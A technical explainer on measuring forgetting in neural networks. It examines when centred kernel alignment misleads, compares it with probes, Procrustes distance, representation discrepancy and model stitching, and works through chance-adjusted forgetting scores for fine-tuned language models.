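CKA maps and linear classifiers have agreed in at least one case. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA on a 66-layer image network and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The extra layers added little, and the network was less accurate (91.3%) than an 18-layer version (94.8%).

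### When there are too few inputs

With few inputs and many features, ordinary CKA is too high. The diagonal of each table holds the dot product of each input with itself, which is a sum of squares and so grows with every added feature. In a dot product between two different inputs, positive and negative terms partly cancel. Given enough features, the diagonal dominates both tables, and they look alike even if the activations are unrelated.

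Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated sets of random activations. If both have P features and there are N inputs, it reduces to P / (P + N + 1). For a layer with 512 features, it gives:

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated random activations |
|---|---|
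| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

A score of 0.84 from 100 inputs could therefore mean that the checkpoints have nothing in common. The features of a trained network are usually correlated and behave like a smaller number of independent features, so the bias is probably lower than in the table.

The correction sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. Corrected scores can range from −1 to 1, and unrelated activations score close to zero. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. The ordinary score rose with the number of features, while the corrected score stayed near zero.

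They then compared the layers of two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, the ordinary score barely changed, while the corrected score was zero. For the unshuffled recordings, the corrected score was slightly positive with brain scans (fMRI) but not with magnetic recordings (MEG). A researcher can easily run the same check on two checkpoints by shuffling the rows of Y and recomputing the score to see how much similarity remains when the inputs no longer match.

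The correction also makes it possible to compute CKA in small batches, which is useful because the activations of every layer for a whole dataset may not fit in memory. Nguyen and colleagues replace HSIC with an unbiased estimate for a batch of n inputs:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

K̃ and L̃ are the tables with their diagonals set to zero. The researcher computes HSIC₁(K, L), HSIC₁(K, K) and HSIC₁(L, L) for every batch, then averages each over all the batches before dividing. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times. They proved that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset taken as one batch.

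Without the correction, small batches would inflate the score. The formula for random activations gives unrelated layers with 512 features a score of about 0.67 in batches of 256. With the correction, batch size seems to matter little. *Objectives Matter* (2023), a study of vision transformers, found no noticeable differences across batches of 32 to 1,024 images and totals of 1,000 to a million images. The corrected estimate does need more than a handful of inputs. For the four inputs in the earlier example, it gives the tripled feature a score of 1 instead of 0.78.

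### Later layers change most

Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to find out where in a network forgetting happens. They trained three kinds of image network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate head for each set. They compared each layer before and after training on the second set. The layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a great deal.

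The pattern also appeared when the categories stayed the same and only their contents changed. For example, a network might learn to recognise "aquatic mammals" from dolphins and later train on whales under the same label. All the categories shared one head, so the changes in the later layers were not simply a result of adding a new head.

Ordinary CKA could exaggerate this contrast. The paper's formula doesn't correct for a small number of inputs, so it would inflate scores most in the early layers, which usually have the most activations in an image network. Two further experiments support the finding without using CKA.

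In the first experiment, the team froze the earliest layers during training on the second task. Accuracy on that task barely fell, so the features those layers had learned from the first task must have suited the new classes too. In the second experiment, they trained the network on both tasks, then reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the last few layers, apart from the head, raised accuracy on the first task substantially, and by much more than resetting the same number of early layers.

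The resets are the strongest evidence because they show that changes in the later layers caused the fall in accuracy. But they don't show that those layers had lost the information, because resetting them also restores their match with the old head, which output accuracy depends on. In the same set-up, Davari and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a new head and no reset.

Ramasesh and colleagues also examined two common ways of reducing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, and replay mixes old examples into the new training. Strengthening either method raised the CKA of the later layers, which suggests that both work by keeping those layers stable. But the paper also gives an example of another method that prevents forgetting even when the later layers change by an arbitrarily large amount.

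Fine-tuned language models show a similar pattern. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) computed CKA between pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of four models, treating each token as an input. The models had different numbers of layers, so the study plotted the scores against relative depth. The later layers changed most in every model and task.

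Cossu and colleagues drew CKA maps for the models they had trained on physics abstracts or wildlife photographs. After every stage, they compared the model with the original, using linear CKA with the corrected batch estimate. The early layers of all five models stayed similar to the originals. In the top layers, similarity was very low for ResNet and ViT, which were trained on labels, but remained high for BEiT, BERT and RoBERTa.

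This matches the probe results on CORe50, where ResNet and ViT lost far more than BEiT. The authors conclude that heavy changes in the upper layers are enough to cause forgetting. Their evidence is weaker than that of Ramasesh and colleagues, because they compared only five models and did not reset any layers. The maps also have no numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the model that drifted more also forgot more. Smaller losses also occurred when similarity stayed high. BERT's top layers remained similar to the originals, yet its probe accuracy on QNLI fell by 4.4 points.

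### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers can teach a language model a new task by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training favours the successful ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved at the new task, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantially more forgetting for the same improvement.

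A lower benchmark score might only mean that the model now answers in a different format. To look for change inside the network, the team ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original model and through fine-tuned versions that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

This measure is labelled CKA in the figure's caption, but according to the text and formulas it is a variant called CKNNA. It includes only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours at both checkpoints, so it compares local neighbourhoods rather than the similarities between all pairs. A CKNNA of 0.56 is therefore not comparable with a linear CKA of 0.56. The gap between the two training methods is still good evidence that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's internal organisation more.

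Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that this drift shows up as forgetting, but another of their experiments makes the link look weaker. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, continued training it on digits alone under hundreds of different settings, and checked which measurements predicted how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the change in its activations explained 52% or 55% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured distance, while the change in its output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. The same amount of activation change could also go with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. This experiment used ordinary distances between activations, which increase even under a harmless rotation. CKA might have done better, but the study did not test it as a predictor.

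### Choosing the inputs

A CKA score compares activations only on the inputs used to compute it. In the four-input example, tripling the first feature gave a score of 0.78 because A and B differed in that feature while C and D differed in the other. If the four inputs' activations had been (2, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), the same change would have tripled all of them, and the score would have been 1.

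The 0.94 and 0.56 in *RL's Razor* therefore apply to paragraphs of encyclopaedia text. These paragraphs are unrelated to the new tasks, so the values are suitable for a question about general English, but they don't show how much either model changed in how it represents computer code, for instance. Cossu and colleagues used data from their control tasks, so their maps show changes in how the models represent tweets, questions and household objects.

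Measuring CKA on several sets of inputs can reveal what a single set would miss. BEiT lost little accuracy on CORe50, perhaps only because it had learned little about wildlife. Its high CKA on household objects can't show whether that is the reason, but measuring CKA on wildlife photographs would help. If CKA is just as high on those, BEiT probably learned little that was new. If it is much lower, training changed how the model represents wildlife and left the rest mostly unchanged, which is what a developer would want from a new stage.

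For text, the researcher must also decide what counts as one input. The table compares individual words in their contexts if every token is an input, and whole passages if each paragraph is. With whole passages, the score probably depends more on subject and style. Two studies of the same pair of checkpoints could report quite different scores for this reason alone.

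## When does centred kernel alignment mislead?

CKA can be low when a network has lost very little and close to 1 when it has lost something important. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* compares CKA with probe accuracy for each block of the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in two parts. The probes measure accuracy on the first part.

| Block | Probe before second stage | Probe after | Change | CKA |
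|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 63.54 | 64.62 | +1.08 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.24 | 69.50 | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.62 | 71.34 | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.64 | 76.52 | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.06 | 78.98 | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| 6 (last) | 85.82 | 80.10 | −5.72 | 0.22 |

Like the last block, discussed earlier, block 5 shows a mismatch. It lost about one point at a CKA of 0.31, no more than block 4 lost at 0.78. CKA was lowest in the block with the largest loss, so it is some use for finding where damage happened, but it is much less use for judging how bad the damage is. In a VGG network, one block lost 6.1 points at a CKA of 0.66, slightly more than the ResNet's last block lost at 0.22.

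The study copied its CKA values from Ramasesh and colleagues, so the probe scores and CKA scores come from separate training runs. That might explain small mismatches, but probably not the large ones in the last two blocks.

CKA also can't distinguish improvement from loss. The second block scored 0.93 in both networks, but its probe accuracy rose by 1.3 points in the ResNet and fell by 1.1 in the VGG. Changes this small may be noise, but the limitation follows from the formula, which gives the same score if the two checkpoints swap places.

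### Stretching and deleting features

The earlier four-input example shows that CKA can be almost the same whether or not a layer loses information. A and B have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while C and D have (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training makes the first feature ten times larger, the layer loses no information, because a linear probe can divide its weight on that feature by ten, but CKA falls to 0.714. If training instead deletes the first feature, A and B become identical, so no classifier can separate them, and CKA falls to 0.707.

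The scores are so close because a very large feature outweighs the others. As the first feature grows, the entries for C and D in the similarity table become negligible, and CKA approaches the score for deleting the second feature, which is also 0.707.

Now suppose the first feature was ten times larger from the start, so that A is at (10, 0) and B at (−10, 0). Deleting the second feature makes C and D identical, but CKA is 0.99995. The larger feature has 100 times the variance of the smaller one, and CKA weights features by the square of their variance, so the larger one counts 10,000 times as much. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that this quadratic dependence holds in general when a single principal component changes.

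### Moving some of the inputs

Suppose the layer in the original example also has a third feature that is zero for all four inputs, and training changes it to 10 for C and D while leaving the other features unchanged. A head that gives the third feature no weight produces the same outputs as before, but CKA falls to 0.03.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far the score can fall in such cases. They take a centred set of activations X, leave a subset S in place and move all the other points the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

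ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over X) × √d

- ρ is the fraction of the points that stay in place. If half stay, the first factor is 1, and if a tenth stay, it is 1/9.
- The second factor compares the average position of the points in S with the typical squared distance of a point from the centre. It is zero if the two groups had the same average position to begin with. That is the case in the example, where A and B average to zero, so the score would go on falling towards zero if C and D moved further.
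- d is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations really use. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i, then d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². Two equal features give 2, but if one is ten times larger than the other, d is only 1.02.

The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the move. Once the distance is large enough, the table of similarities after the move shows little except which group each input belongs to, so CKA measures how well that grouping matches the original table.

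A single outlier can also lower CKA sharply, even if all the other inputs keep their positions relative to one another. With 10,000 inputs and activations that use 100 dimensions, moving one input from a typical distance to very far from the centre brings CKA close to 0.001. Even to bring CKA down to 0.7, that input would need to be about 30 times as far from the centre as a typical input.

Such outliers occur in trained networks. Davari and colleagues note that later work by Nguyen and others traced the blocks of near-identical layers in large ResNets to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. An easy precaution is to recompute CKA without the inputs farthest from the centre and see whether the score changes much.

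The theorem also covers shifts that don't affect how well a classifier works. If a flat boundary separates the two groups, one group can slide any distance parallel to it. The same classifier still separates the groups with the same margin, but CKA falls as before.

Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images from a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and found linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. Then they moved the points of one class in a direction that kept them from crossing any of the boundaries. CKA quickly dropped towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still label both versions of the activations with over 90% accuracy.

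Replacing the dot product with another kernel doesn't reliably help. In a test with two artificial clouds of points, moving one cloud brought CKA below 0.2 both with dot products and with a kernel whose value falls with distance. Only a very narrow version of that kernel was unaffected, and it mostly compares close neighbours.

### Training a network to show a chosen map

The researchers moved those points by hand. They also tested whether training could change CKA without changing what a network does. They took a trained network and trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while matching a target map of CKA scores between its layers.

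| Target map | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4 |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin | 85.3 to 85.7 |

The maps closely matched their targets, and accuracy fell by about half a point. It fell the most, to 84.3, when the team made the layers as different as possible under the distance-based kernel. The team also removed the block pattern from wide ResNets, making their maps nearly identical to that of a narrow network. Accuracy went from 93.9 to 93.3 at double width and from 93.7 to 94.1 at four times the width, so the pattern can't be essential to what these networks compute.

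In the network whose layers had all become similar, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. Nobody had designed the training to do this, but it is the kind of change the theorem describes.

These experiments show that CKA can change without a matching change in accuracy, but they don't show that this happens often. Ordinary training doesn't optimise a network to match a target CKA map. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA or on recent work that uses it, and that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications. They advise most caution when researchers don't know how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. This is less of a problem for someone comparing checkpoints from their own training run. But a new training stage could plausibly move the representations of one old class away from the rest as the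 model learns new classes, and the resulting fall in CKA would look like heavy forgetting.

### High scores after real damage

Something similar to the near-perfect score after deleting a small feature happens in real language models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) used ten BERT models pre-trained from different random weights. For each of the last five layers, it deleted between 100 and 767 of the 768 principal components, starting with the smallest, and then trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A good similarity measure should report a larger change when the probe does worse.

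Deleting small components of a representation could substantially lower probe accuracy while CKA barely changed. In one study's test, a version of CCA that weights directions by importance tracked probe accuracy best, followed by Procrustes distance, another similarity measure, with CKA far behind. The ranking depends on the test, since CKA beat the CCA measure on some of the study's other benchmarks. Procrustes distance was the most consistent.

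*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) ran a similar test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It counted a deletion as detected when the altered activations differed from the originals more than the activations of two separately trained networks differ from each other. On average, CKA reached this threshold only after 99% of the components were deleted, compared with about 90% for the paper's proposed measure. The threshold is demanding for work on forgetting, because two checkpoints of one model are usually much more alike than two separate networks. Even so, the test shows that CKA gives little weight to the smaller components.

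Centred kernel alignment (CKA) could miss forgetting because a rarely used ability may depend on directions in the representation with little variance. These directions contribute little to CKA, so it could stay high while the ability disappears. Computing CKA on inputs that require the ability would help, since the relevant directions should vary more among them.

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found high CKA alongside badly damaged outputs. They trained a network to label every pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to, first on 15 kinds of object and then on five more. To test a layer, they passed its activations from the later checkpoint directly into the next layer of the original network and checked how well the combination labelled the original 15 kinds.

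In tests of two training methods that penalise changes to important weights, the combined network kept about 90% of its original score through the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features. The score fell sharply in the decoder, which turns features into labels, but centred kernel alignment (CKA) showed only a minor change there.

The labels explain much of this, because photographs in the second stage still contained old objects, but these were labelled "background". With one of the methods, the combined network still recognised people and bicycles when the researchers joined the checkpoints just before the third decoder layer, but labelled the same regions as background when they joined them one layer later. A different loss function, which allows "background" to include any old class, removed this sudden change.

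High CKA was therefore a poor guide to the outputs, but it may have better reflected the information in the network. Connecting the checkpoints directly counts any mismatch as damage, including a harmless rotation. When Kalb and Beyerer froze the encoder and retrained the decoder on all the classes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 23.8% to 35.1% with one method and from 26.4% to 36.2% with the other. A network that had trained on all the classes at once reached 54.6% after the same retraining, so the encoder accounted for much of the remaining gap.

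### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two images with nearly the same pixels usually produce similar activations in a network's early layers, whatever its weights are. Two checkpoints therefore share a pattern of similarities that comes from the inputs, which raises their CKA. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers had high CKA in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful to a linear probe.

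Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. They compute a table of similarities K₀ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each checkpoint's table K:

K′ = K − αK₀

Here α is the least-squares regression coefficient, the sum of products of matching entries in K and K₀ divided by the sum of squared entries of K₀. The result may no longer be a valid table of dot products, so they remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it. They then compute CKA from the corrected tables as usual.

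| First layer of two ResNets | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Both with heavily randomised weights | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| One pre-trained, the other fine-tuned from it | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, the two random networks looked more alike than a network and its fine-tuned version. But this demonstration used only 20 images, so it can't separate the effect of the inputs from the small-sample bias described earlier.

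Cui and colleagues ran a larger, more convincing test. They compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether each pair scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, none of the trained pairs did with ordinary CKA, but all of them did with corrected CKA. In the deeper blocks, none did with either version, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes and the networks had learned different features for them.

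This weakens the evidence that early layers barely change during forgetting, at least where that evidence comes only from CKA. The probes, freezing experiments and layer resets described earlier don't have this problem. A simple check is to compute CKA between the original checkpoint and an untrained network of the same architecture. If their early layers already score 0.9, a score of 0.95 between two checkpoints is little evidence that those layers kept what they learned in training.

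Correcting CKA by regression discards the similarity that comes from a layer preserving the structure of its inputs, even though that structure is useful information. The correction is therefore appropriate for studying what training added, but raw CKA is better for checking whether the activations changed at all.

### Other ways to compare checkpoints

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) divides comparisons into those of activations and those of outputs. Two networks that behave differently must have different activations in some layer, unless the whole difference comes from the last layer. But networks with different activations can still behave the same, as the shuffled-features example showed. Three alternatives to CKA address parts of this problem.

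Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. If the activation matrices X and Y are each centred and scaled so that their squared entries sum to 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. This sum can be used as a similarity score, which equals 1 for a perfect fit. Like CKA, Procrustes distance ignores rotations and overall scale, but it weights directions by their variance, whereas CKA weights them by the square of their variance. Low-variance features therefore count for more in Procrustes distance than in CKA.

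Procrustes distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first checkpoint to the third can't exceed the sum of the two steps between them. One minus CKA doesn't satisfy it, so researchers should compare each checkpoint directly with the original instead of adding up CKA losses over several stages.

Another measure allows any linear map, not just a rotation. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, define representation discrepancy as

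D = min over T of max over x of ‖h(x) − T h′(x)‖

where h(x) and h′(x) are a layer's activations for input x at the earlier and later checkpoints, and T is a matrix. D is the largest error for any input after the best linear map has turned the later activations back into the earlier ones. If D is zero, any linear classifier that worked on the old features has an exact equivalent on the new ones.

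For the changes described above, the measures give:

| Change | Is information lost? | CKA | Procrustes similarity s | Discrepancy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal features becomes ten times larger | no | 0.714 | 0.774 | 0 |
| One of two equal features disappears | yes | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| A feature disappears that was a tenth as large as the other | yes | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 1 |
| C and D move 10 units along an unused feature | no | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0 |

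Procrustes similarity does a little better than CKA but makes the same kinds of error. Only D separates the harmless changes from the losses. D is also directional, so it stays at zero if the later checkpoint gains features and keeps the old ones, whereas CKA falls.

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet on 50 small tasks in sequence and found that D closely tracked the fall in probe accuracy. Differences in D accounted for 88% of the variation in representation forgetting on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet. They also used an upper bound on D to predict that forgetting would grow with each new task and then level off, that deeper layers would forget more and sooner, and that wider networks would forget more slowly. The probe results matched these predictions. On both datasets, forgetting on the first task levelled off after about ten more tasks.

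The measure depends on the single worst input, so one outlier can determine the result. It is in the units of the activations, so a value of 1 may be large in one layer and trivial in another. It also counts the loss of any direction, even if no task needs it.

D fails when features outnumber inputs, because a linear map can then fit almost any activations exactly. Kornblith and colleagues raised the same objection to CCA. This could affect the experiments of Kim and colleagues, since each block of their standard ResNet has 8,192 activations and a two-class task from CIFAR-100 has only 1,000 training images. If they fitted the map to the full activations, the errors they measured may partly reflect how long they trained it. Researchers using D should have many more inputs than features and hold out some inputs to test the fitted map.

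Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. In the usual procedure (described by Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*), the experimenter freezes the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of another, then trains a linear layer with a constant term to connect them. The accuracy of the combined network is the measure of similarity.

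To study forgetting with stitching, one would connect the lower layers of the later checkpoint to the upper layers of the earlier one. Kalb and Beyerer did this without a connecting layer. Running the test both with and without that layer would be more informative. If the direct connection fails and the trained one succeeds, the features have changed in a way that a linear layer can undo. Stitching can also detect information in a middle layer that the old upper layers can use but a linear probe can't.

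Training a layer to connect two networks can make them look too similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite work by Smith and others in which networks that relied on different visual cues still performed well when joined. When the connecting layer is trained on the correct labels, it can learn to solve the task itself. Training it to match the second network's activations avoids this but can be too strict, because it penalises differences that would not affect the later layers' output.

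Their solution replaces each training image with a substitute. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the lower network responds almost as it did to the original image. The connecting layer then learns to reproduce the complete upper network's responses to these substitutes. If the upper network relies on details that the lower one ignores, the substitutes will lack them and the connecting layer will learn a poor match, which lowers the score on ordinary images. The team tested this on separately trained image networks, so its value for checkpoints of one model is unknown.

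### When does CKA have to be high?

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a CKA close to zero. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, a study of when networks that solve the same task must resemble each other, prove this with a simple construction. Both networks use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and equally large. One has M copies of the first feature and a single copy of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and M copies of the second. Each network divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. The CKA between them is

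2M / (M² + 1)

The CKA score is 1 with one copy of each feature, 0.20 with M = 10, and 0.02 with M = 100. Both sets of activations contain the same information, because an invertible linear map connects them. M copies of a feature affect CKA in the same way as one copy that is √M times larger, so this is another form of the stretching problem.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove a positive result for a corrected CKA, which merges duplicate features, removes differences in scale and drops redundant features so that each distinct feature counts once. Unlike raw CKA, the corrected score must be 1 if a linear map with a constant term exactly connects two networks' activations in two neighbouring layers and the task makes real use of the features, and it approaches 1 as the match improves.

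Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, the quality of a fitted linear map should follow behaviour more closely than raw CKA does. They haven't tested this, and an earlier study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi attribute that result to the many randomised and poorly performing networks in the comparison. A badly damaged checkpoint might resemble those networks more than the ones their theory covers.

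Yamins and Nayebi prove that when the raw CKA score is very close to 1, the two sets of activations must also have a good Procrustes fit, meaning that a rotation and a change of scale turn one nearly into the other. This fit is relative to the total variation in the activations, so it can be good even when a feature that accounts for little of that variation is missing. In the example where CKA was 0.99995, the deleted feature accounted for less than 1% of the variation, but it was the only one that separated C from D.

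## How is a control task scored when the model answers in text?

A current language model's last layer predicts the next token, so the model can answer exam questions or sums in text without a new head for the control task. The experimenter asks the checkpoints from before and after a training stage the same questions and compares their answers. Neither checkpoint is fine-tuned first, because fine-tuning could restore lost abilities before the test.

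The result is an output accuracy, which can fall when the model phrases its answers differently. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code assigned the right answer to a variable and printed it. Others gave a number instead of the letter of an option. A scoring program that searches for "Answer: B" marks both kinds of answer wrong. When the team used another language model to extract the answers, the most extreme results became milder, but the general trends stayed the same.

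Worked examples in the prompt reduce such problems but bias tests of truthfulness or safety, which are meant to show what a model does by default. The team therefore ran those tests only when both checkpoints had been trained to follow instructions.

### Counting the answers that flip

In a multiple-choice test, a model gets some answers right by guessing. If it guesses correctly before a training stage and answers incorrectly after it, the change looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this using only the accuracy before the stage (a₁), the accuracy after it (a₂) and the number of options (k).

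The first step is to count the questions whose answers flip between right and wrong over a training stage. F is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it. B, which measures backward transfer, is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right. If a₁ and a₂ are the average accuracy before and after the stage, then a₁ − a₂ = F − B, so the change in accuracy shows only the difference between F and B.

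The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. All wrong answers are then failed guesses, which make up (k − 1)/k of all guesses. Lucky guesses make up the other 1/k, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. Before the stage, their share of all questions is

x₁ = (1 − a₁) / (k − 1)

A flip from right to wrong by chance requires a lucky guess before the stage and a wrong answer after it. If these are independent, the expected share of such flips is

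F_chance = x₁ × (1 − a₂) = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The same reasoning gives the same number for flips from wrong to right. Chance-adjusted forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative.

The ceiling is the share of questions that the model knew before the stage, and so the most it could forget:

a₁ − x₁ = (k·a₁ − 1) / (k − 1)

The ceiling is a form of headroom, but its baseline is random guessing rather than a network without pre-training.

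Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no answer goes from wrong to right. F is then 10 points. Lucky guesses before the stage were 20/3, or 6.7%, of the questions, and 30% of those is 2 points. Chance-adjusted forgetting is therefore 8 points, with a ceiling of 73.3. The 2025 preprint by Harmon and colleagues and the final version, published at ICLR 2026, both give "about 6%" for this example, but the formula in both versions gives 8.

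The example is also slightly unrealistic, because if guessing turns 2% of the answers from right to wrong, it should turn 2% from wrong to right. For accuracy to fall by 10 points, F would then have to be 12, and chance-adjusted forgetting would be 10.

### Do models guess at random?

The formula removes too few chance flips even if a model does guess at random. It treats lucky guesses as having the average probability of being wrong after the stage, which is 30% in the example. But if the model still doesn't know the answer, it will guess wrong three times out of four, so the expected number of chance flips would be 5 points instead of 2.

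The error is easiest to see in a model that has forgotten nothing. Suppose it scores 80% on a four-option test both times. It guesses on 26.7% of the questions and gets a quarter of those right, which is 6.7% of the test. The formula subtracts 1.3 points for chance, but the actual number of flips depends on how the model guesses.

| How the model answers what it doesn't know | Flips from right to wrong | Reported forgetting |
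|---|---|---|
| Same choice both times | 0 | 0 |
| New random guess each time | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Always C before the stage, always A after it | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The true amount of forgetting is zero in every row. A result of three or four points could therefore come from guessing alone.

Dividing chance-adjusted forgetting by the ceiling, by contrast, understates the share of knowledge lost. If the model forgot everything and guessed every answer, its accuracy would fall to 25%. F would be 60 points and the correction 5, so chance-adjusted forgetting would be 55. That is well below the ceiling of 73.3 because a quarter of the forgotten answers would still be right by luck.

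To check the correction, Harmon and colleagues ran every test with at least three random seeds and calculated a second measure, which counts only answers that agree across two seeds. The two measures were highly correlated across the benchmarks, so random variation is unlikely to explain the main patterns. This doesn't rule out the case in the last row of the table, because a model that always answers C on questions it can't solve gives the same answer with every seed. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help detect this.

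The study's results also suggest that models don't guess afresh each time. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model, had 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer, and the team suspects that its last training stage barely changed it. With four options and the model's ceiling of 79, new random guesses would have left about three points of each. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks have different numbers of options, but INTELLECT-2 probably repeated many of its guesses.

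### Losses at each stage

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 pairs of checkpoints, nearly all of them released models trained for practical use. The table gives chance-adjusted results over all subjects, as percentages of the questions. The ceilings ranged from 48 to 79.

| Stage | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
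| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Training to follow instructions | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training after pre-training | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training after pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training after instruction training, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
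| Reasoning training after instruction training, much data | OpenThinker, INTELLECT-2 and others | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

The team calls forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above that. The flips are worth counting because gains can offset losses in the average. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.6% of the answers went from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right, so its average would have fallen by only a point or two.

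Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct is an outlier mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so its result of 21.4% is poor evidence of lost knowledge.

The team found that "no single factor robustly explains" the results in the last row. Models trained on a mix of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code. The highest figure in the row, 28.8%, is for OpenMath2. Its starting scores match those of the Llama 3.1 base model elsewhere in the study, so the comparison may include the effects of learning to follow instructions. Without OpenMath2, the highest figure is 17.7%.

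The study found no systematic difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, whereas in *RL's Razor* reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. *RL's Razor* is better evidence about the training method itself, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same model both ways and compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. The study compared released models, which also differ in their data and starting points, and its result shows that such differences can outweigh the effect of the training method.

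The losses by category need careful interpretation. They were often heaviest in "culture", where Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of the answers during instruction training, but that category contains only two small tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge", the other category with heavy losses, includes a test of counting objects.

The gains in mathematics are also hard to interpret, because on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the base models answered directly while the instruction-trained models reasoned step by step first. Some of the improvement may come from that reasoning rather than from anything the model learned during the stage.

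### Lost knowledge or failed elicitation?

Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may count a fact as forgotten when the model still stores it but no longer produces it in response to the prompt. They cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), who found that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task a prompt calls for, rather than erasing its capabilities. A different prompt can then restore an ability that seemed lost.

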